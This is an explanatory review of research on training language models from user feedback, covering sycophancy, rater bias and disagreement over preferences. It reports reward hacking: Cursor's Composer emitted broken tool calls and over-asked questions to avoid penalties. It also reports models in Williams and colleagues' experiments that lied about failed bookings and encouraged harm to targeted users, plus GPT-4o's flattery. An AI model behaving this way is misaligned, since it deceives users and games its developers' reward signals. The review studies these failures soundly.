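Jin and colleagues turned the feedback into preference pairs. For example, if a user asked for more statistics, a language model revised the answer to add them, and the researchers recorded the revision as preferred and the earlier answer as rejected. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on the pairs with DPO. They had also replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama to avoid training on ChatGPT's text, so the preferences attributed to users were between two answers they had never seen.

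Many requests had no useful follow-up. For each of these, the researchers generated 64 answers and used a reward model to pick the best and the worst. They gave the reward model a "persona", a short summary of the user's tastes that a language model had written from their earlier conversations. The user's history therefore influenced the choice, but the user never judged any of the answers.

For the main test, OpenAI's o3 model estimated how 100 WildChat users would compare each system's answers with the ones ChatGPT had originally given them. Training on the guided revisions raised Llama's win rate from 32.5% to 52.0%. Training on revisions the model wrote without seeing any feedback raised it to 46.3%, so about 14 of the 20 points came from preference tuning in general and about 6 from the users' comments. With personas, the win rate was 51.3%, compared with 47.9% for a reward model that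 ignored them. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test that has no user histories, the model scored 35.2% after training on guided revisions and 34.7% after training on unguided ones.

Ten people also compared 50 answers each, and preferred the two trained versions to untuned Llama in 72.6% and 74.0% of cases. This supports the claim that the training helped, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the users' feedback, because the reported comparison was with untuned Llama.

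The raw feedback was also of little use until the researchers filtered it. Guided revisions improved the main score by more than 20 points when a reward model was used to remove poor examples, but by only 2.5 points without it. Filtering was reasonable because some users had given harmful feedback or contradicted their own earlier requests. But which users' comments counted then depended on how the reward model had been trained.

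*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses neither rewritten answers nor a reward model. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and requires a yes or no. The model answers yes and adds that water is wet. The user complains that they wanted only yes or no.

The method then calculates the probability of each word in the original answer twice, once as before and once with the complaint added to the prompt. The training signal for each word is:

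signal = log(probability with the follow-up / probability without it)

If the complaint cuts the probability of a word from 0.5 to 0.1, the signal is about −1.6, and training makes the word less likely in similar situations. A word whose probability stays the same has a signal of zero. If the user's next message is an unrelated arithmetic question, the signals are all close to zero, so a change of subject has little effect on training.

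Kleine Buening and colleagues produced about 50,000 examples from about 14,000 conversations in WildFeedback, a subset of roughly 3% of WildChat conversations selected for signs of feedback. They compared each model before and after training. They also trained a model only to imitate the logged answers, to check that any gains didn't come from copying ChatGPT.

| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2.0 (AI judge) | IFEval (following instructions) | ArenaHard-v2 (maths and coding) | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) |
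|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 58.1 |
| Trained on selected follow-ups | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 58.0 |
| Trained to imitate the logged answers | 18.9 | 73.2 | 3.1 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 62.5 |
| Trained on selected follow-ups | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 63.3 |
| Trained on random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 62.4 |

The follow-ups clearly contain information that the logged answers don't. Most of the gains are small, though, and the smaller model got worse at maths and coding. Selection mattered less than it had for Jin and colleagues, perhaps because irrelevant messages have little effect on this method.

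The same paper reports much larger effects for personalisation. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original more than 85% of the time, and after 200 interactions, more than 95%. Another language model with a fixed set of preferences played the user and also judged the results. Real users are less consistent and may stop using the model before they reach 50 interactions.

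Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that their method maximises the user's hidden reward function under idealised assumptions about how users respond. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains in those assumptions, because a follow-up reveals what a user wants only if the user noticed the fault and asked for the right correction.

### Cursor's five-hour training cycle

Neither of those studies tested its trained model on live users. Cursor, which makes an AI-assisted code editor, has done so with its coding model, Composer. The company describes the method in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026), which is the only source for the figures below.

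Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments. Jackson and colleagues say it is much easier to simulate the programmer's computer than the programmer, who oversees the work and changes direction. So Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on real customers' interactions with it. Cursor releases a version, collects billions of tokens (words or fragments of words) from these interactions, and converts people's responses into rewards. It then adjusts the model's parameters and runs tests to check that the new version isn't significantly worse. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

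Speed matters because the feedback should come from the version the company is training. Complaints about last month's model may concern faults the current model no longer has. Jackson and colleagues describe the signal as noisy even when the data is fresh, and say that progress requires large batches.

Cursor reports the following changes from A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, on Composer 1.5:

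- the measure of edits that remained in the codebase rose by 2.28%
- the measure of dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%
- the delay before a response fell by 10.3%

The post doesn't give sample sizes or error ranges, or specify whether the first two changes are relative or in percentage points. If 60% of edits had survived before, the new figure would be about 61.4% if the change is relative and 62.3% if it is in percentage points. Either increase would be useful to a company with many customers. But an edit can also survive because nobody has noticed a bug in it, so a count of later bug fixes would be a better test of quality.

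The post describes two ways Composer came to avoid negative feedback. The first involved tool calls, the commands a model issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, and Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

If a successful attempt earns +1, a failed one earns −1, and the model succeeds at a hard task 20% of the time, a genuine attempt earns −0.6 on average. A broken call earned nothing because Cursor discarded the example. As training made genuine attempts less likely, broken calls became more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

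The other problem was that Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function never made it worthwhile to stop asking. Jackson and colleagues say the editing rate would have fallen sharply if they hadn't intervened. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function, though they don't explain how.

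They argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in live use, because real users want to finish their work and will object. This argument has some merit, since a model that cheats in a simulated test just gets a higher score. With the clarifying questions, though, Cursor credits its monitoring rather than its users' objections. Users are also unlikely to object to faults they enjoy, as OpenAI discovered in 2025 when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users.

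Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer as coding agents take on longer tasks and users check in only every few hours. Each piece of feedback should then be more informative, because the user will be judging a finished result, but it will be harder to tell which of many earlier steps caused the success or failure.

### Psych-101 and Centaur

Psychology experiments produce a more controlled kind of behaviour data. Psych-101 contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments, which researchers transcribed by hand into ordinary text. In one example record from Binz and colleagues, a participant chooses a certain 3 points over an 80% chance of 4. Other experiments involve slot machines, memory tests and weather forecasts based on tarot cards.

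In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) used the collection to train Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B. They trained it to predict only the participants' responses, not the instructions around them. They trained the model on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest.

Centaur gave the choices people made a typical probability of 64% (a geometric average, calculated from the published scores). The figure was 56% for plain Llama and 57% for existing psychological models, which researchers had designed for particular tasks. Centaur beat those specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted behaviour better than they did when a familiar task had a new story about magic carpets, and when a slot-machine game had three options instead of two. It predicted behaviour better than plain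 Llama in logical reasoning, which the training data excluded.

Binz and colleagues acknowledge that their participants come mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. The records also include little about individual differences such as age or personality, and they leave out experiments that don't translate well into text.

Critics mainly object to describing Centaur as a model of cognition. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) praise the dataset in *Not Even Wrong* but argue that Centaur models behaviour without the thinking behind it. A theory of memory should rule out some results, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones. In their view, Centaur could learn that pattern as easily as the real one if it appeared in the data. They also point out that nobody has tested people on the text versions of the experiments, and that many of the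 original participants saw images or had to respond at a set pace.

Another criticism concerns a task in which people choose a spaceship, land on a planet and look for treasure. Each ship usually flies to one planet but sometimes lands on the other. If a ship makes an unusual landing and the traveller finds treasure, a person who repeats what worked will take the same ship again, while a person who plans will take the ship that usually goes to that planet. Centaur's simulated choices include both strategies and mixtures of them, in proportions similar to people's. But *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for this kind of planning, so matching the pattern isn't evidence that it chooses the way people do.

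Orr and colleagues observe that the published paper makes weaker claims than the preprint, which had called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition. The paper also partly answers the complaint about mechanisms, because it uses Centaur to improve a theory that people can understand. The researchers began with a simple rule for how participants choose between two products with expert ratings. They then examined the choices that Centaur predicted but the rule missed, and found that people sometimes trusted one good expert over several weaker ones. A revised rule that allowed for this fitted the data about as well as Centaur.

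For alignment, the more important gap is between predicting a choice and knowing what the person values. The participant who took the certain 3 points gave up a gamble worth 3.2 on average. They may dislike risk, which an assistant managing their savings should respect, or they may have miscalculated and would welcome a correction. Even if Centaur predicted the choice perfectly, the assistant couldn't tell from the prediction which explanation is true. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument already assumes perfect prediction, so it would still apply to a better Centaur.

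Experiments could still help with part of the problem. In many of them, the researchers set the payoffs and told participants to earn as many points as possible, so the researchers know roughly what participants were aiming for and can measure how far they fell short. Calibrating β requires this sort of evidence. It is much less clear that error rates from slot-machine games would apply to someone choosing between two pieces of medical advice.

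### What users know about the use of their records

The participants in Psych-101 had signed up for experiments, and Binz and colleagues say that the individual studies obtained ethics approval where it was required. The people in WildChat agreed to have their conversations collected in return for free access to ChatGPT, but they might not have expected a language model to write a profile of their tastes years later. Jin and colleagues list privacy-preserving personalisation as a subject for future work. Kleine Buening and colleagues write that learning from users must come with suitable transparency, consent and governance, but they don't say what would be sufficient.

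Cursor says in its post that it trains on real interactions, but the post doesn't mention consent, whether customers can refuse, or how long the company keeps the records. Terms of service or product settings may cover these points. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. In that case, the employer may own the code, while the edits and complaints used for training come from employees who never agreed to their use.

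Withdrawing consent is difficult after a model has been trained. Deleting a stored conversation doesn't remove its influence on the model's parameters. When new versions appear as often as every five hours, a conversation may already have influenced the model before the user finds the relevant setting.

Outside researchers have little information either. Cursor has disclosed two failures and three test results, but not the full reward function or the data needed to check whether the fixes worked. Telling users more might also change the data. Jin and colleagues expect people to give more feedback if they know that a model will learn from it, and some of them may try to teach it the wrong thing.

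## When do people's choices misreport what they value?

An honest and attentive user can still choose the worse answer. Suppose Maria has quarrelled with her brother and asks a chatbot late at night whether to send him an angry message. One answer takes her side and offers to sharpen the wording, and the other suggests waiting until morning. Maria picks the first, and the developer records that she preferred it.

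The record could mislead the developer for several reasons. Maria might regret her choice by breakfast, so it wouldn't reflect what she endorses after thinking it over. Or the answer might have sounded perceptive but been wrong about how her brother would react. Or Maria might think it over for a week and still want to hurt him. Her preference would then be stable and well informed, but that wouldn't mean an assistant should help her. Time to reflect could prevent the regret, and better information could expose the wrong prediction, but neither would resolve the third case.

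### Why heavier use can go with lower welfare

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates regretted choices with a bowl of potato chips at a party. When a guest has eaten nearly all the chips, the host may conclude that the guest loves them and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes somebody will take it away. An online platform that judges its content by clicks and viewing time can make the same mistake, even if its only aim is to make users happy.

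Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a considered self, and counts only the considered self's welfare. The user looks through a stream of posts or videos. Each item is worth v on average to the considered self, and looking at it takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, the considered self wants to continue with probability q. Otherwise it has had enough, and further items are worth nothing to it. But the impulsive self wants one more item with probability p, and whenever it does, the user carries on without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. For a user who visits the platform, the averages are:

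items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The terms with q cover the time when the user wants to be there, and the terms with p cover the overrun. The overrun adds to the number of items but subtracts from welfare. If v is 2 and W is 1, the formulas give these results:

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
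| Holds the user's considered interest for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.90 | 0.91 | 20 | 0 |

A platform that records only how long people stay would see usage rise from 10 items to 14 whether it had made its content more satisfying or just harder to put down. If it keeps making its content harder to put down, usage climbs to 20 items, at which point the user gains nothing from a visit. Beyond that, the user expects to be worse off for visiting and stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey" and point out that the people who delete their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

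Content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable, so moreishness isn't always harmful. If v rises from 2 towards 3 as p increases in this example, welfare climbs to nearly 15 at a p of about 0.68 and then falls. The platform would need evidence besides usage to know when to stop raising p.

The model is built on the assumption that the considered self's preferences are the ones that count, and it describes social media feeds rather than chatbots. But a chatbot developer who rewards continued use has the same problem of interpretation, and using ratings instead may not solve it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined feedback from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, on conversations with the potential to disempower users in ways they would regret. Conversations where this potential was moderate or severe received thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline. The paper suggests that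 short-term approval may be a poor guide, but also that some people may have a lasting wish to defer to an assistant. A developer can't tell which is true from a thumbs-up alone, and would have to ask the same people again later.

### Long, confident and agreeable answers

Raters also misjudge the answers they are scoring. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers check answers for ten kinds of error while another group scored the same answers for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

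The researchers then gave the models hidden instructions to sound assertive or cautious. They checked a sample of the answers themselves and compared their results with the crowdworkers'. With no instruction about tone, the workers reported factual errors in 4.3% of answers and the researchers in 20.3%. The figures were 2.2% and 24.6% for assertive answers, and 7.1% and 12.5% for cautious ones. The workers therefore ranked the three styles in reverse order of accuracy, with assertive answers first and cautious ones last. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

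The researchers admit that they weren't strictly unbiased, but the gap is large. They told the workers to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, and paid them 60 pence for each pair of answers. The workers also marked an answer as less factual when it appeared under the wrong question, though its facts hadn't changed. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression of an answer, which then influences how they judge particular faults.

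Workers in the same study preferred longer answers up to the point where repetition became a problem. Length still seems to predict human choices. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an analysis in which an AI annotator followed a rule of preferring the longer answer. It matched 57.1% of human choices in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM, compared with about half for coin flips. A model that won 57.1% of its votes against an otherwise equal opponent would rate about 50 points higher on Arena's scale. Some of this preference is reasonable, since a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs.

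Agreement with the user is harder to assess, because the user may be right. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data in terms of 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then tested which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, but no feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

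In a second experiment, which used 266 misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues had crowdworkers without internet access compare a persuasive answer that endorsed a misconception with one that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. The crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was more plausible. The reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the endorsement higher in 45% of the hardest cases.

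Using this reward model to choose among many answers only partly reduced sycophancy. The researchers instructed a model to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 answers to each misconception, and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of these answers were still sycophantic. A scorer that always ranked truthful answers highest would have reduced that to about 25%, so the reward model often scored a sycophantic answer above a truthful one.

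Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) revisited the question at Meta in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using a method that separates warranted agreement from flattery. An AI grader labelled each claim a user made with a category such as valid, invalid or contested, then scored how strongly each answer agreed with the claim. They applied the method to Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, to Chatbot Arena, and to Community Alignment, a dataset in which people from five countries chose among four answers. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people chose the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the share in which they chose the one that agreed less.

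| Dataset | Chose the more agreeable answer | Both equally agreeable | Chose the less agreeable answer | Gap | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Raters' overall preference for agreement is modest, and it is often strongest where the user is right. This weakens the simple explanation that models flatter people because raters generally like flattery. But Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement when the user had an indefensible view of a dispute, as in Maria's case. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that a model could learn to associate agreement in general with reward, even from data in which most of the agreement was justified.

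HH-RLHF dates from 2022 and Community Alignment is much newer, but the datasets also differ in who answered, what they talked about and what the researchers asked them to judge, so the table doesn't establish a decline over time. Community Alignment still suggests that a strong taste for agreement isn't inevitable.

Developers can't escape these biases just by replacing people with AI judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that Llama 3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly preferred padded answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter ones. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 AI judges, but it used a single rubric and cautions against generalising from it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used AI judges to train a small Llama model, with rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. Emphasising these values raised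 the model's rate of unwarranted agreement by about 3 percentage points. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Small biases in feedback can have large effects when a company trains a model on that feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, led it to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively.

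OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included changes to the model's use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

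Suppose the main training signal scores an honest answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 1 point higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, the honest answer leads by 0.2 points (0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1). If the main signal's weight drops to 60%, the honest answer trails by 0.1, so training rewards flattery even though neither signal has changed.

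Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and users in small A/B tests seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and none of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured it. The company weighed the good results against a few people's subjective impressions and chose to launch.

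The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear to OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night the company tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised afterwards to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was testers' impressions and A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch. It would announce smaller updates and explain their known limitations.

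The account came out within a week of the rollback and contains no test scores or signal weights, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. But it does show why the A/B tests were a poor safeguard, since they measured users' approval, which the new reward signal was already training the model to win. The testers were useful because they judged the model by a different standard.

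### What happens when a model trains on simulated users

OpenAI reversed its update after a few days. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already explored what might happen if a developer kept training on user feedback. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on feedback from users simulated by other language models. They used KTO, a method that resembles DPO but learns from single conversations rated good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up data. They repeatedly collected new conversations, had the simulated users rate them, and trained the model again.

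They set up four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy-style chats, users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use or violence, and the model learned to provide it.
- In booking chats, the booking tool failed and users disliked hearing about the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.
- In advice chats, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The model learned to leave out the risks, because users who went ahead had a good experience and gave better ratings later.
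- In political chats, the model learned to agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful.

Not everyone would reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues also tested therapy chats in which only 2% of users did. The model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else sensible advice. It gets the most approval this way, because encouraging everyone or no one would lose the approval of one group. In the main experiment, a background description in the prompt implied that the user was either gullible or independent, but the model still treated the two groups differently when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

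The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy chats. Having GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training often helped. In booking chats, however, this filter stopped the model from lying about bookings but left it steering users away from making them, which is harder to detect. In therapy and political chats, the filter removed most of the harmful examples, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

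Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed the problem. When only 2% of users rewarded harm, the trained model scored about the same as before training, presumably because the test questions didn't contain the cues that set off the behaviour. Adding safety data improved the test scores but didn't make the therapy chats much safer.

No real users took part in the experiments, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble. They acknowledge that the link between harmful actions and good experiences in the advice chats is unrealistic. The experiments therefore can't show how often such behaviour would arise in a commercial product. Their argument requires only that a small minority of real users reward harmful answers and that a model has enough information to identify them. Both seem plausible for an assistant that remembers past conversations. Cursor's coding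 model found much milder ways to avoid bad feedback from real customers.

### When the answer changes the rater

Williams and colleagues cite evidence from real people in a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, which found that RLHF can lead models to mislead outside annotators into approving wrong answers to factual and coding questions. A paid annotator is harder to mislead than a user in one respect, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge it, but it can still learn tricks that work on most people.

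An answer can also change what the rater thinks about their own life. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people read about a dispute and imagined themselves as the person most observers had judged to be in the wrong. They then saw an AI answer that either took that person's side or agreed with the observers. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds of chat discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not.

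After the live chats, people who used the sycophantic model were more convinced that they were right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The sycophantic model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain the effect.

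Cheng and colleagues measured intentions immediately afterwards, so the results don't show whether fewer people went on to apologise. The researchers also couldn't know who had been at fault in the participants' own conflicts. But the experiments show a problem with asking people what they think on reflection. If Maria's chatbot persuades her that her brother was entirely to blame, she may endorse its advice the next morning because of what it told her. Users may also not notice the influence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which people rated sycophantic models as less biased.

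### Are preferences the wrong target?

If a system can change the judgements developers use to score it, developers need another standard. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that satisfying preferences would not be the right goal even if developers could measure them perfectly.

Choices can misreport values partly because a preference ranks one option above another without recording why. People usually choose for reasons that involve richer ideas such as honesty, health or beauty. Two users may prefer the same blunt review of their writing, one because it is honest and the other because it is short. They will choose differently when the honest review is the long one, and a developer who knows only their earlier choices has no good way to predict that.

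People's choices may also misreport what they value because some values may have no common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may be unable to say that either option is better, yet not regard them as equal. A slightly higher salary in the new country might not settle the choice, as it should if the two were equal. The Bradley–Terry formula can't represent this because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

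One alternative is to model a decision in three steps. A person first evaluates the options separately by each value that matters, then weighs those evaluations against one another as far as the situation allows, which can leave some options unranked, and finally decides. This model represents the reasons for a choice, but it is more complicated and has to learn what words like "helpful" mean.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' deepest objection is to the idea that AI systems ought to match people's preferences. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, requires a person's preferences to be consistent but not acceptable, so a consistently cruel person meets its requirements. Preferences also change over time and conflict across situations, so it is unclear what matching them would mean. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should follow standards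 suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate those standards. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant might help Maria write to her brother but refuse to help her hurt him, whatever she prefers.

The best reply is to accept most of this but point out that developers still need evidence about preferences. An assistant can't be helpful without estimating what the user is trying to do, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves say in their analysis of helpfulness. Their suggestions for learning values also rely on people's decisions, giving more weight to those made after longer deliberation. And people can hardly agree on standards for an assistant unless somebody finds out what each of them would accept. Similarly, a doctor's duty to give good care sometimes means refusing what a patient asks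 for, but a doctor who never asked what patients wanted would do the job badly.

On this view, a choice is evidence of what someone values, and it has to be interpreted. OpenAI wrote something similar after the GPT-4o episode: a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but the company is responsible for interpreting feedback correctly. A reward model that predicts approval perfectly has nothing left to learn if approval is the goal, but if approval is only evidence, the developer still has to find out whether people liked an answer because it was accurate or because it sounded confident.

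Role-based standards would deal with Maria's wish to hurt her brother more directly than preference matching does. They wouldn't remove raters' errors, because somebody still has to judge whether an answer meets the standard. Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge answers against one such standard, factual correctness, and the workers still trusted the assertive answers most. A written standard also has no effect on a release unless somebody tests the release against it. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the April update went out.

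## Why do people disagree about the same answer?

InstructGPT's raters disagreed about more than a quarter of the comparisons, even though they worked from the same instructions. Some of that disagreement was probably carelessness, which a developer would want to remove, but some may have come from lasting differences between people, which a developer might want to keep.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to tell their father that they won't be coming home for the holidays. The chatbot writes a short, frank message for them to send, and adds that the airline will refund their ticket. Raters could disagree about this answer for at least eight reasons:

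| Source of disagreement | Example | A way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency within one person | A rater gives the answer 7 out of 10 on Monday and 5 on Tuesday, without having changed their mind | Show the same person the same answers again, in a different order |
| An ambiguous item | The user may want a message to send or advice about a phone call | Clarify the question and see whether disagreement falls |
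| Taste | One rater likes short messages, and another finds them cold | Vary the style but not the content, over many questions |
| Values | One rater puts duty to parents first, and another puts independence first | Ask for reasons, and compare choices with an earlier questionnaire about values |
| Culture | Where one rater lives, people would expect an apology first | Have people in several places judge the same answers, and compare differences between places with differences within them |
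| Knowledge | One rater knows that this type of ticket is non-refundable | Tell everyone the missing fact and ask again |
| Situation | One rater has recently lost their own father | Ask the same people in different circumstances |
| Change over time | After a year of using chatbots, a rater is tired of their usual phrasing | Ask again after several months, and compare the results with repeats after a few days |

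Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, use a broader classification that divides the causes of disagreement into features of the item, the task and the rater. They also distinguish systematic variation, which a model could learn to predict, from random variation.

The causes can overlap. People from different backgrounds may read an ambiguous sentence in the way usual where they live, so their disagreement comes from both ambiguity and culture. In one study that Xu and Jurgens cite, members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academics, and the two groups may have differed in both knowledge and values. In another, people's moral values influenced what they found offensive more than their geographic or cultural background did.

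Change over time is particularly hard to measure because researchers have to find the same people again. Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that tiredness and question order alter people's answers during a task, but researchers can learn little from this about how people's preferences change over a year.

### Telling noise from disagreement

Suppose 100 people compare two answers, A and B, and split 50–50. They may all be indifferent and choosing at random, or half may firmly prefer A and half B. Asking the same people again a week later would help distinguish these cases. About half would repeat their first choice if they were choosing at random, and nearly all would if they had firm preferences. Asking another thousand people wouldn't help, because the split would probably be about even either way.

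Repeated judgements from one person aren't enough either. If someone picks A ten times out of ten, their preference is clearly stable, but we still don't know how many other people share it.

The two kinds of evidence fit together in a simple model. Each person has their own probability of picking A. Call the average of these probabilities m and their variance V. Then:

agreement between two people = m² + (1 − m)²

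agreement of one person with themselves = m² + (1 − m)² + 2V

The gap between the two rates is 2V, so it measures how much people's leanings really differ. If everyone chooses at random, V is 0 and people agree with themselves no more often than with strangers. If half of people always pick A and the other half always pick B, V is 0.25 and the gap is 50 percentage points.

Having the same raters repeat comparisons would also show how much of the disagreement in InstructGPT came from random error and how much from firm differences in taste. If it was all random error, the raters would have agreed with themselves about 73% of the time, the same as with one another, rising to every time if it was all taste. Repeating 500 comparisons would be enough to estimate this self-agreement rate to within about 4 percentage points.

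People may be less consistent than developers expect. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. People choosing between two options would contradict themselves this often if they departed from their usual answer about 15% of the time. If InstructGPT's raters were equally inconsistent, only about 2 percentage points of their disagreement would come from lasting differences between them. The tasks were different, so this comparison is only a reason not to assume that every split vote reflects a difference in values.

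The model assumes that the second judgement is independent of the first, so people who remember their earlier choice will seem more consistent than they are. Consistency also doesn't show that a judgement is sound. A rater who always picks the answer on the left will be perfectly consistent as long as the answers stay in the same order. If raters each settle on a different reading of an ambiguous question, their disagreement will look as stable as a difference in values. A developer who finds stable disagreement still needs the other tests in the table to explain it.

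### The Moral Machine

The largest attempt to measure cultural differences in judgements about AI is the Moral Machine, an online game in which players choose the outcome they prefer when a self-driving car's brakes fail. In one scenario, the car can stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories.

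The game varied nine factors: whether the characters were humans or pets, how many there were, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were crossing legally, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. The researchers could then estimate how much each factor affected people's choices, averaged over the others.

Players most strongly favoured humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare younger characters than older ones, a split of roughly 75 to 25. They had weaker preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people.

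Some of these preferences conflict with official policy. In 2017, a German government commission on automated driving ruled out distinguishing between people by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues don't think governments have to follow public preferences on this, but they warn of a backlash the first time a self-driving car sacrifices a child.

To compare countries, the researchers took the 130 with at least 100 players and grouped those with similar results on the nine factors. Three clusters emerged:

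- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster contains Japan and Taiwan, along with Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some places with French influence.

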